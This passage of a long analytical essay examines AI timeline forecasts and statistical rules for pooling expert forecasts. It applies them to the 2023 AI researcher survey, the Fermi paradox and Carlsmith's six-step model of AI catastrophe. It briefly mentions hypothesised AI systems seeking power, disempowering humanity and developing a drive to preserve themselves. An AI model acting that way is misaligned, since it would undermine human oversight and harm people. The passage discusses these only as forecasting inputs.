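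Whether to focus on work that helps only if AI arrives early depends mainly on how much more an hour of work achieves in that case. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 25%. Ignoring diminishing returns, such work is the better choice if, when it succeeds, it does more than three times as much good as work that helps only if AI arrives later. If the chance were 10%, it would have to do more than nine times as much good. A broad distribution therefore doesn't settle which work to choose, but someone who has only a median of 2033 or 2038 lacks the probability of early arrival needed to make the comparison.

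Ord agrees that governments and academics should prepare more for early arrival. The disagreement is about people who already work on AI risk. Ord suspects they may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. Since Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Another critic thought the field was preparing too little for early arrival, because much research on problems other than alignment has no plan for AI arriving soon.

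### The forecasts of November 2026

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have since changed considerably. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and said its authors felt "somewhat more confident" because their model and evidence had improved.

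Three months later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

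Events with a 4% chance do happen, and METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, the authors looked for faults in the model rather than treating the result as bad luck, though they could not reach firm conclusions about where it had gone wrong. Their August distribution may have been too narrow in the near term. Their January ranges for superintelligence had stretched over more than a century, but forecasters can give ranges that long and still be overconfident about the next year.

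All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a range of probabilities for one date, not a range of dates, so it doesn't show how late such AI might arrive if it doesn't arrive before 2028.

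Lifland and colleagues used six methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and the central estimates ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. One method keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and another extends a graph from Anthropic of how much of its research AI performs. An error in the figures about Anthropic would move several of the dates together, like the shared error $c$ in the earlier model, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

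*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many other forecasters also reconsidered their timelines in response to the METR report, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. If they all moved to earlier dates because of one report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer largely supporting METR's findings, thinks people are updating too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the METR report is evidence about the automation of AI research but not about what follows. Sceptics of short timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that beats top experts at everything, because that step may need slow-to-collect data from other fields. The report therefore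 should not change the mind of anyone who expected progress to stall there.

Recent forecasts, however, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and only slightly. As a small example, the median expert in LEAP's spring survey predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

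Widening the late tail would make this shared underestimate of progress worse. Correcting for it would require moving the whole distribution earlier. But eighteen months of fast progress is a short record, and the corrected forecast would be too early if progress stalled where Tadepalli's sceptics expect.

The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although Lifland and colleagues urge companies and governments to do so. Someone might see a 50% chance that AI outperforms experts before 2028 if there is no slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond then. They would then put the overall chance of such AI before 2028 at 40%.

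## How should whole forecasts be combined?

Researchers can combine full distributions by different rules, and the choice matters most in the tails. When two forecasters are confident but far apart, the common rule of averaging their probabilities gives a distribution more than twice as wide as either of theirs, while other rules give one no wider than if the two had agreed. The pooled distributions so far have come from averaging probabilities. That rule overstates the uncertainty of good forecasters who have separate information, but it is usually safer for surveys about AI, where experts share much of their evidence and may be overconfident.

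### The main pooling rules

Suppose two forecasters hold normal distributions with means of 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. Let $F_i(y)$ be the probability that forecaster $i$ gives to a result of $y$ or less, and let $w_i$ be that forecaster's weight, here one half. The linear pool averages these probabilities at every value:

$$F(y)=\sum_i w_iF_i(y).$$

The pooled forecast has a mean of 2. By the law of total variance, its variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so its standard deviation is 2.24. It has two peaks, like the earlier pool of guesses at 2030 and 2050. *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that pooling normal curves this way can produce heavy tails, lopsided shapes and several peaks.

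Quantile averaging fixes a probability $u$ and averages the values that the forecasters attach to it:

$$F^{-1}(u)=\sum_i w_iF_i^{-1}(u).$$

The two forecasters' 90% quantiles are 1.28 and 5.28, so the combined 90% quantile is 3.28. Repeating this for every probability gives a normal curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the forecasters' means does not affect the curve's width.

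An analyst can take the median of the forecasters' quantiles instead of the average. If three forecasters have curves of the same shape centred on 0, 4 and 5, the median is the curve centred on 4, and it would stay the same if the third forecaster moved from 5 to 50.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the heights of the curves, $f_i(y)$, after raising each to the power of its weight, and then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one:

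$$f(y)\propto\prod_i f_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

With weights of one half, this also gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. With a weight of one for each forecaster, the standard deviation falls to 0.71, which makes sense only if the two had independent evidence. With either set of weights, the pool gives zero probability to any outcome that one forecaster considers impossible.

Quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool give different results when the forecasters differ in confidence. If the second forecaster's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, quantile averaging gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The logarithmic pool gives more weight to the more confident forecaster, so its mean is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 1.3. The linear pool has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3.

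For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool is the same as the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the pooled odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

Analysts also call this the log-odds mean because it averages the logarithms of the odds. They can extend it to a whole distribution by applying it to the cumulative probability at each value. For the two forecasters at 0 and 4, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of 0.72, so it is narrower than either original.

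The last column of the table is for the ten forecasters from earlier, who all had a median wait of eight years for a technology. Nine had a narrow lognormal curve and one had a wide one.

| Rule | Standard deviation, two forecasters | Chance of a result above 5 | Chance of a wait over 30 years, ten forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 2.24 | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| Average of quantiles | 1 | 0.13% | 1.2% |
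| Logarithmic pool | 1 | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.72 | 0.02% | 0.09% |

Quantile averaging removes most of the tail in the first example but keeps it in the second. The forecaster with the wide curve has a 99% quantile of 130 years, compared with 20 for the others, so the average 99% quantile is 31 years. Using the median instead removes this forecaster's influence and gives a 0.05% chance of a wait over 30 years.

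### Are averaged probabilities too wide?

Averaging probabilities works badly when the forecasters are well calibrated. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, showed that a linear pool, or weighted average, of calibrated experts' forecasts is less well calibrated than the individual forecasts. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that for yes-or-no events, any weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) points out that the problem extends to forecasts of when something will happen.

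Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, calculates the size of the excess. For squared errors, it follows from two earlier identities. Let $V$ be the average variance that the forecasters state and $D$ the variance of their best guesses. The linear pool has a variance of $V+D$. If the forecasters are right about their own uncertainty, their average squared error is $V$. The squared error of their average best guess is smaller by $D$, which makes it $V-D$. The pool's variance is therefore too large by $2D$.

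In the example of 25 forecasters whose private signals are each as noisy as the prior is uncertain, each forecast has a variance of 50 and the best guesses typically have a variance of 24. The linear pool's variance is the sum, 74, which gives a standard deviation of 8.6 years, but the typical error of the average guess is only 5.1 years. The pool therefore puts an 8% chance on arrival more than 12 years after the average guess, when the true chance is about 1%.

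Quantile averaging does better here, giving a standard deviation of 7.1 years and a 4.5% chance of an arrival that late, but its forecast is still too wide. Krüger proves more generally that, under mild conditions, quantile averages of such forecasters are also underconfident, though no more so than linear pools.

In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl and colleagues recommended averaging quantiles. They proved that this produces a combined forecast with the same mean as averaging probabilities but a lower variance. They also compared the two methods on growth and inflation forecasts from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters.

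*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes another remedy: dropping the forecasters with the lowest and highest means before averaging probabilities. A third remedy is to correct the pool using its past record. If outcomes fell near the middle of the pooled distribution too often, a statistician can calculate how much to narrow the next one. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, let this correction change over time and tested it on nine exchange rates and American inflation. Calibration generally improved, but accuracy improved most where the original forecasts had been badly calibrated. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be corrected this way because they have no record of past outcomes.

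### Extremizing

For yes-or-no questions, extremizing usually means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. The analyst raises the pooled odds to a power $a$ greater than one. With $a=2$, a probability of 80% (odds of 4) becomes 94% (odds of 16).

Whether a combined forecast should be more extreme than the individual forecasts depends partly on the prior. In Satopää's example, two doctors use different tests and each give a patient a 90% chance of being healthy. If half of such patients are healthy and the tests err independently, each doctor's odds are 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 81 to 1, or 98.8%. But if 90% of such patients are healthy, neither test has changed the odds, and the combined forecast should stay at 90%. Any adjustment should therefore move the forecast away from the prior, which need not be 50%.

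How far to move the average forecast depends on how much information the forecasters share, as Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) show with a model of overlapping evidence in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average of a team working closely together needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot. An analyst needs earlier questions with known answers to find the right amount, or even the right direction.

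In 2014 Satopää, Baron and colleagues compared several rules for combining forecasts, using 69 geopolitical questions from a forecasting tournament with about 1,300 forecasters. They scored each rule by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (one for yes, zero for no), so lower is better. The extremized geometric mean of odds did best. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds beat both the average probability and the median.

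Later results from the forecasting site Metaculus are less favourable. On 847 resolved questions, with more weight on recent forecasts, raising the pooled odds to the power 2.5 improved the Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.115 and worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, from 0.370 to 0.386. Metaculus forecasters seem to have been underconfident in the early years and better calibrated later, so a correction that suited the early questions would have been too strong for the later ones.

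Extremizing is riskiest in the tails. Squaring the odds turns a 10% chance of very late arrival into 1.2%. If the forecasters had all based that 10% on the same evidence, the analyst would have removed most of the tail without any new evidence.

### Overconfident forecasters and shared evidence

The proof that linear pools are too wide assumes that the forecasters are calibrated, and the pair at 0 and 4 are unlikely to be. Their average squared error is smallest when the outcome is 2. Each is then off by 2, so the average is at least 4, although each states a variance of 1. Two calibrated forecasters might disagree this much once, but not regularly.

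Analysts can therefore partly test a group for overconfidence before outcomes are known, because its average squared error can never be less than the variance of its best guesses. When AI experts forecast American labour-force participation in 2050, disagreement made up 62% of the total variance and their own uncertainty 38%. Their average squared error will therefore be at least about 1.6 times the variance they stated, whatever happens in 2050. In LEAP's first rounds, the split was 51% to 49%. The experts' average squared error would roughly equal the variance they stated even if the panel's average forecasts were exactly right, and any error in those averages would make the experts overconfident.

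The same reasoning shows how overconfident forecasters would have to be for the linear pool to have the right width. If their actual average squared error is $A$, the squared error of their average forecast is $A-D$, which equals the pool's variance, $V+D$, when $A=V+2D$. In the forecasts of American growth to 2030, disagreement was 16% of the variance, so the pool has the right width if experts' typical errors are about 18% larger than they stated. For LEAP's questions, the errors would have to be about 75% larger. Averaging probabilities could therefore be too cautious for LEAP, but for growth, mild overconfidence would be enough to justify the extra width.

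Experts are often overconfident. Hora found that an equal-weight linear pool of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than the experts themselves. In data from training exercises, most of the improvement came with the first five or six experts. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, suggest that linear pools have succeeded so often in practice because they widen forecasts that were too narrow.

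Quantile averaging provides less protection. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) applied it to 49 studies in which experts had answered questions with known answers. In 28 of the studies, a statistical test rejected the accuracy of the combined distributions at the 5% level. If the distributions had been accurate, chance would have produced about two or three rejections.

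Shared evidence is harder to correct for, because no pooling rule can reveal an error that every forecaster makes. In the example of 25 forecasters, the shared error had a standard deviation of four years and the individual errors had one of two years. If the forecasters overlook the shared error, each states a standard deviation of two years. The error of their average has a standard deviation of 4.0 years, but the linear pool gives 2.8, quantile averaging gives 2, and multiplying all 25 curves together, as if the evidence were independent, gives 0.4. The linear pool comes closest but is still too narrow.

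### Tests on language models

Recent tests of pooling rules on language models give some support to averaging probabilities. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for probabilities on prediction-market questions, without letting them search for information. On 94 questions resolved after the models' training data ended, averaging the probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.313, and taking the median gave 0.343. Averaging the log-odds did worse than both.

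All these scores are poor, since answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The models were evidently much too confident. This probably explains the ranking, because when forecasts differ, the log-odds mean keeps more of their confidence than the average probability does. Douven also trained a statistical model on 160 earlier questions to weight the forecasts. It scored 0.241, only slightly better than answering 50% every time.

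In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 70 language-model forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events. They formed 1,121 pairs of weaker models and checked how often each pair's combined forecast did at least as well as the strongest single model in its group.

| Rule | Equal weights | Weights learned from other questions |
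|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 6.2% | 28.1% |
| Average of log-odds | 4.6% | 7.5% |

The choice between the two equal-weight rules made little difference. Learning the weights helped much more, especially for averages of probabilities. The learned weights did not have to add up to one, so they could also lower every probability when the models predicted "yes" too often. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model did not consistently improve the results.

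Log-odds averaging preserves the forecasts' confidence when they agree. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) counts this as a practical advantage when combining repeated runs of one forecasting system, but even in that setting, log-odds averaging did not consistently beat the plain average.

The ranking of methods can differ for human forecasters. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) combined the first thirty forecasts on each question in a tournament and found that the median generally did better than the average. The median limits the effect of a few extreme forecasts, but it doesn't help when most of the group is overconfident, as in Douven's test.

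### The 2023 survey under two rules

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities separately for two questions, one about automating every task and the other about automating every occupation. Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions with equal weight and took the median. The table gives the years by which each combined distribution reaches a 20%, 50% and 80% chance.

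| Question | Rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The middle date for occupations is 2110 in Adamczewski's table but 2116 in the original paper. The table's last row also includes the answers about occupations, which were much later, so the difference between the middle dates in the first row (2047) and the last (2073) can't be attributed to taking the median alone.

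The published figures are enough to separate the effect of adding a question from the effect of changing the rule. If an analyst had averaged the probabilities for both questions with equal weight, the chance in 2051 would be less than 50%, because the occupations curve is at 20% and the tasks curve is below 80%. The median date would therefore be later than 2051 even without a change of rule, so the added question could account for much of the shift.

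The pooling rule mainly changed the tails. In 2110 the tasks curve is at 80% and the occupations curve at 50%, so their average is 65%, which leaves a 35% chance of a later date. The median rule leaves only a 20% chance of a date after 2103. On the early side, the average would be above 35% in 2051, while the median rule reaches 20% in 2048. Adamczewski also changed the curves fitted to each person's answers, but this made very little difference.

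Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, which provides a check that doesn't rely on fitted curves. For automation within 20 years, the average probability was 35% for tasks and 12% for occupations, while the medians were 30% and 2%. Switching between the task and occupation questions changed the result by 22 to 28 percentage points, while switching between the average and the median changed it by only 5 to 10.

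Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. The median was attractive mainly because it is convenient: it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities for each year or the median of the years for each probability. Adamczewski suspected that this equivalence was a theorem but had not found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* had already shown that it holds under certain conditions. The equivalence fails with only two forecasters, because the median of two numbers is their average.

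The median is also fragile when opinion is polarised. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many respondents were close to 0% and many others close to 100%. If 51 out of 100 people are near 0% and the rest are near 100%, the median is near 0%. If two of those 51 switch sides, the median jumps to nearly 100%, while the average moves by only about two points.

Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds because many respondents' curves were at or indistinguishable from 0% or 100% for nearly every year. A single 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, unless another respondent gives 100%, which makes the result undefined. Raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every one above 90% to 90% solves this problem and gives roughly the same result as averaging the probabilities, but it treats 1% and 0.1% as the same answer.

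Adamczewski illustrates why this matters with two experts who give an event chances of 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, although that expert now considers the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Which method is better depends on whether the expert who says 0.1% has good evidence for it or is overconfident.

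*Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the same 1% and 10% to argue for the plain average when someone has no idea which expert to trust. If one of the two is right and each is equally likely to be, the chance of the event is the average, 5.5%. If the first forecast drops to 0.1%, the average drops only to 5.05%. This small change is correct because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the second expert is right.

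Epoch AI applied this distinction in an older review of AI timelines. It combined models with rival assumptions in a linear pool, adding up each model's probability of arrival weighted by the chance that its assumptions were correct. It used the geometric mean of odds for the overall judgments of people and forecasting groups, who had presumably already weighed the arguments. The middle 80% of the combined distribution ran from 2032 to 3022 for the models and from 2025 to 2107 for the judgments. These ranges come from different forecasts, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the combining rule alone. However, Epoch AI warned that the dates from the models were especially sensitive to how it combined the models.

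## What changes when the forecast is itself a probability?

For a single yes-or-no event, one probability is the forecaster's full distribution. An expert who gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI has also given a 90% chance that it doesn't happen, whereas an expert who expects AGI in 2034 has not said how late it could arrive. Averaging probabilities for a yes-or-no event therefore doesn't hide a tail. But differences between the estimates still matter for some decisions, and the calculated risk can be badly wrong when it is a product of several steps.

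### Three estimates of one risk

Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%, and nobody knows which of them to trust. With equal weights, the average is 20.3%. We can apply the law of total variance by counting a catastrophe as one and its absence as zero. An event with probability $p$ then has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099, 0.09 and 0.25 for the three experts, or 0.117 on average. The variance of the three probabilities, which measures the experts' disagreement, is 0.045. The total variance is 0.162, and disagreement makes up 28% of it.

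But 0.162 is also the variance of any event with a 20.3% chance. If all three experts had answered 20.3%, disagreement would have been zero and the total would have been the same. Disagreement here only changes how the uncertainty about the event is divided between the law's two terms. An analyst can calculate both terms from the best guesses alone when they are probabilities of a single event, whereas finding the total for arrival dates requires each forecaster's full distribution.

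Unlike a range of dates such as 2032 to 2036, the range from 1% to 50% is therefore not a range of possible outcomes. A forecaster's doubts about their own probability can likewise be averaged into a single probability. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that a candidate's probability of winning is 70%, and a 60% chance that it is 45%, should forecast 55%.

The organisers of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked the safety leaders whose timelines appeared earlier how probable they thought human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. The median of the 59 answers was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. By the same calculation as for the three experts, disagreement made up about 26% of the variance. Some of that disagreement may reflect different readings of the question.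 One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, while another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked separately about human extinction from AI. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of superforecasters' and experts' answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. Differences at the bottom of that range hardly affect the average probability, as the earlier example of 1% and 0.1% showed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that four months of discussion,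 with rewards for good arguments, did little to bring the two sides together (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025).

Answers to such questions can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the organisers asked members of the public for the total risk of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was below one in ten million. Experts may be influenced too. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%, and one reader of the results suspected that the experts had been reluctant to move far from that number. If so, the experts agreed partly because they shared an error.

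### When disagreement still matters

Disagreement matters a lot when the same unknown risk applies many times. With ten equally dangerous launches of AI systems, the chance of all ten being safe is 90% if the first of the three experts is right about the risk of each launch, 35% if the second is and 0.1% if the third is, for an average of 42%. If the risk of each launch were known to be 20.3%, the chance would be only 10%. Each safe launch is also evidence for the lower estimates.

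| | All three experts say 20.3% | The experts say 1%, 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in one launch | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Chance of ten safe launches | 10% | 42% |
| Risk of the eleventh launch after ten safe ones | 20.3% | 3.5% |
| Value of learning which expert is right | 0 | 6.3 |

The last row concerns a single launch. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution that prevents it costs 15. Without further information, the precaution is worth buying because the expected loss without it is 20.3 units. If a study could reveal which expert was right, the buyer would need the precaution only if it was the third expert. The average cost would then be (1 + 10 + 15)/3, or 8.7 units, so the study is worth up to 6.3 units. If all the experts agreed on 20.3%, such a study would be worth nothing because there would be no disagreement to resolve.

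In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues look for questions that could do this for AI. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' views of AI risk. They then measured how much the answer to each question would inform participants about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

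A study can be valuable only if the different probabilities behind a forecast correspond to something it can discover. A 10% risk can be the average of two equally likely risks, such as 9.9% and 10.1%, or 1% and 19%. It can also be the average of a one-in-ten chance of a 99.1% risk and a nine-in-ten chance of a 0.1% risk. Learning which risk applies would barely change the forecast in the first case but would change it greatly in the last.

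Disagreement also makes the choice of average important. For the three experts, the mean is 20.3%, the median is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 9.4%. If they had agreed, all three averages would have been the same.

### The Fermi paradox

An argument about alien life shows what happens when the number of trials is enormous. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. Astronomers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets per star with planets, the fraction of those planets where life arises, the fraction of those where intelligence follows, the fraction of civilisations that others could detect, and how long detectable civilisations last. Most calculations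 use a best guess for each factor.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) explain the problem with a simpler example in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1, and the product of the best guesses is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of none is $3.7\times10^{-44}$. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

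The average chance for a single star is one in a billion in both calculations, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. The chance of an empty galaxy differs because all the stars share the same nine unknown factors. If a few of those factors are very small, life fails to arise almost everywhere. This is the same effect as in the ten launches example, but with 100 billion stars. The mean number of civilisations is 100, but half of the time the factors imply fewer than about nine.

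Sandberg and colleagues then turned to published estimates for the real Drake equation. They picked one published value at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The results had a median of 100 civilisations and a mean of 53 million, but 30% were below one, a level at which we are probably alone in the galaxy. About 10% were so low that we would probably be alone in the observable universe. But 64% of the original estimates were above 100, and anyone who took one of those at face value would consider an empty galaxy practically impossible.

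This method still relies on the spread of best guesses, which Sandberg and colleagues consider too narrow because the scientists were overconfident. When they used their own assessment of what is known about each factor, the chance of being alone rose from 30% to 52% for the galaxy and from 10% to 38% for the observable universe. The increase comes mainly from the origin of life. They gave its rate a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, a judgement others could reasonably dispute.

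### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk from AI into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070:

1. People become able to build AI systems that can plan and act on their own at a high level.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways.
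5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.
6. This is an existential catastrophe.

Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities to get about 5%, and later raised that estimate to about 10%.

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow, applied the Fermi paper's method to this model in 2022. Bates adapted the steps to a contest question about AI escaping human control. The question assumed that AGI would be invented and had no 2070 deadline. Forty-two readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk gave a probability for each step, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. For each of 5,000 artificial forecasts, Bates picked a random respondent's answer separately for each step and multiplied the answers.

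Slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were above 50%. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the headline figure. Multiplying the average answers for the steps had given 18.7%.

Bates explains the fall by noting that a high answer can't make up for a low one when the answers are multiplied. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to only 1.3%, even if the sixth is 100%. This explains why so many of the products were low, but not why the average fell so far. Commenters asked for other averages of the same survey, which make it possible to separate the causes.

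| Calculation | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers for each step, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Combine random people's answers, then average the products | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average the products | 17.3% | 2.3% |

In the first column, the top two figures are almost the same, as they should be when the steps are drawn independently. Allowing for uncertainty about each step did not reduce the mean. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean of odds, which gives very different results depending on whether it is applied before or after the multiplication.

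The 1.6% also depends on a few very low answers. Dropping the lowest and highest tenth of the answers for each step, as a reader suggested, raised the figure to about 7%. Bates agreed that this was an important limitation, although low products remained common.

### Answers that belong together

The bottom row of the table shows the main difficulty. When each person's six answers stay together, the mean is 17.3%, almost twice the mean when the answers are shuffled. A few missing answers may account for some of the gap, but most of it presumably arises because people who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high ones for others.

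Two steps are enough to show the effect. Suppose half of the respondents say 0.9 for both steps and the other half say 0.1 for both. The first group's product is 0.81 and the second group's is 0.01, for an average of 0.41. If an analyst draws each step from a different person, the four combinations give 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and the average is 0.25. For any two steps with probabilities $X$ and $Y$,

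$$E[XY]=E[X]\,E[Y]+\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

The covariance measures how much the two answers rise and fall together, and here it equals the missing 0.16. If one group had said 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.1 and 0.9, the covariance would have been negative, the average product would have been 0.09, and shuffling would have overstated the risk.

The figure of 0.41 also makes sense as a prediction. The first step starts with a 50% chance. If it happens, the group that gave it 0.9 is nine times as likely to be right as the group that gave it 0.1. The chance of the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so the chance of both steps is half of that, or 41%. Shuffling leaves the second step at 50%, which treats the first step as no evidence about which group to believe.

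The error from mixing different people's estimates grows with the number of steps. One commenter imagined a person who gives 10% for each of Carlsmith's six steps and another who gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing each step's probability at random from one of the two people gives an average of 2.6%.

Experts' views on different questions about AI risk do seem to be related. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and found two clusters. People in the first expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own, and they also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought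 researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Carlsmith's model treats whether AI seeks power and whether people can stop it as separate steps, so a similar pattern among people estimating those steps would make their answers correlated. The evidence for this is indirect because the survey measured agreement with statements rather than probabilities. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 10% of the people invited took part.

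Participants in the 2022 tournament who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Different views of AI can't easily explain that. Some people may be more pessimistic in general, or more willing to write down large numbers.

Whether to keep a person's answers together depends on why they are correlated. If respondents hold rival theories of how AI will develop, shuffling answers between them produces forecasts that neither side believes. If some people give high numbers for everything out of habit, the correlation is partly an error, and removing it could help. Bates acknowledged that correlated steps were a serious weakness of the method but found only modest correlations in the survey, mostly involving the difficulty of making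 AI safe. A four-step version also showed the same general pattern. Bates considered an error of about a half tolerable when people were unsure of the risk by a factor of ten or more.

The Fermi paper has a smaller version of this problem. Sandberg and colleagues treated the factors as independent, then checked two physical processes that could link them, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts. Each had only a modest effect. But they tested only for correlations in nature. The estimates could still be correlated, because an astronomer who is optimistic about one factor may also be optimistic about the next.

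Other readers of Bates's essay objected to the list of steps. In Carlsmith's model, a catastrophe requires every step on the list, so extra steps and low answers always lower the estimated risk. Someone could instead list the things that must all go right for humanity to be safe. With two such requirements and the same respondents at 0.9 and 0.1, shuffling gives a 25% chance of safety and therefore a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 59% when each respondent's answers stay together. The same method can make the risk look too low or too high, depending on how the question is set up. Bates had found no other model with explicit steps and probabilities, and agreed that the structure needed a separate analysis. Carlsmith's model also assumes that only one AGI is ever built. If each new system carries a risk, the calculation for repeated launches applies as well.

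### When to use a mean and when to use a median

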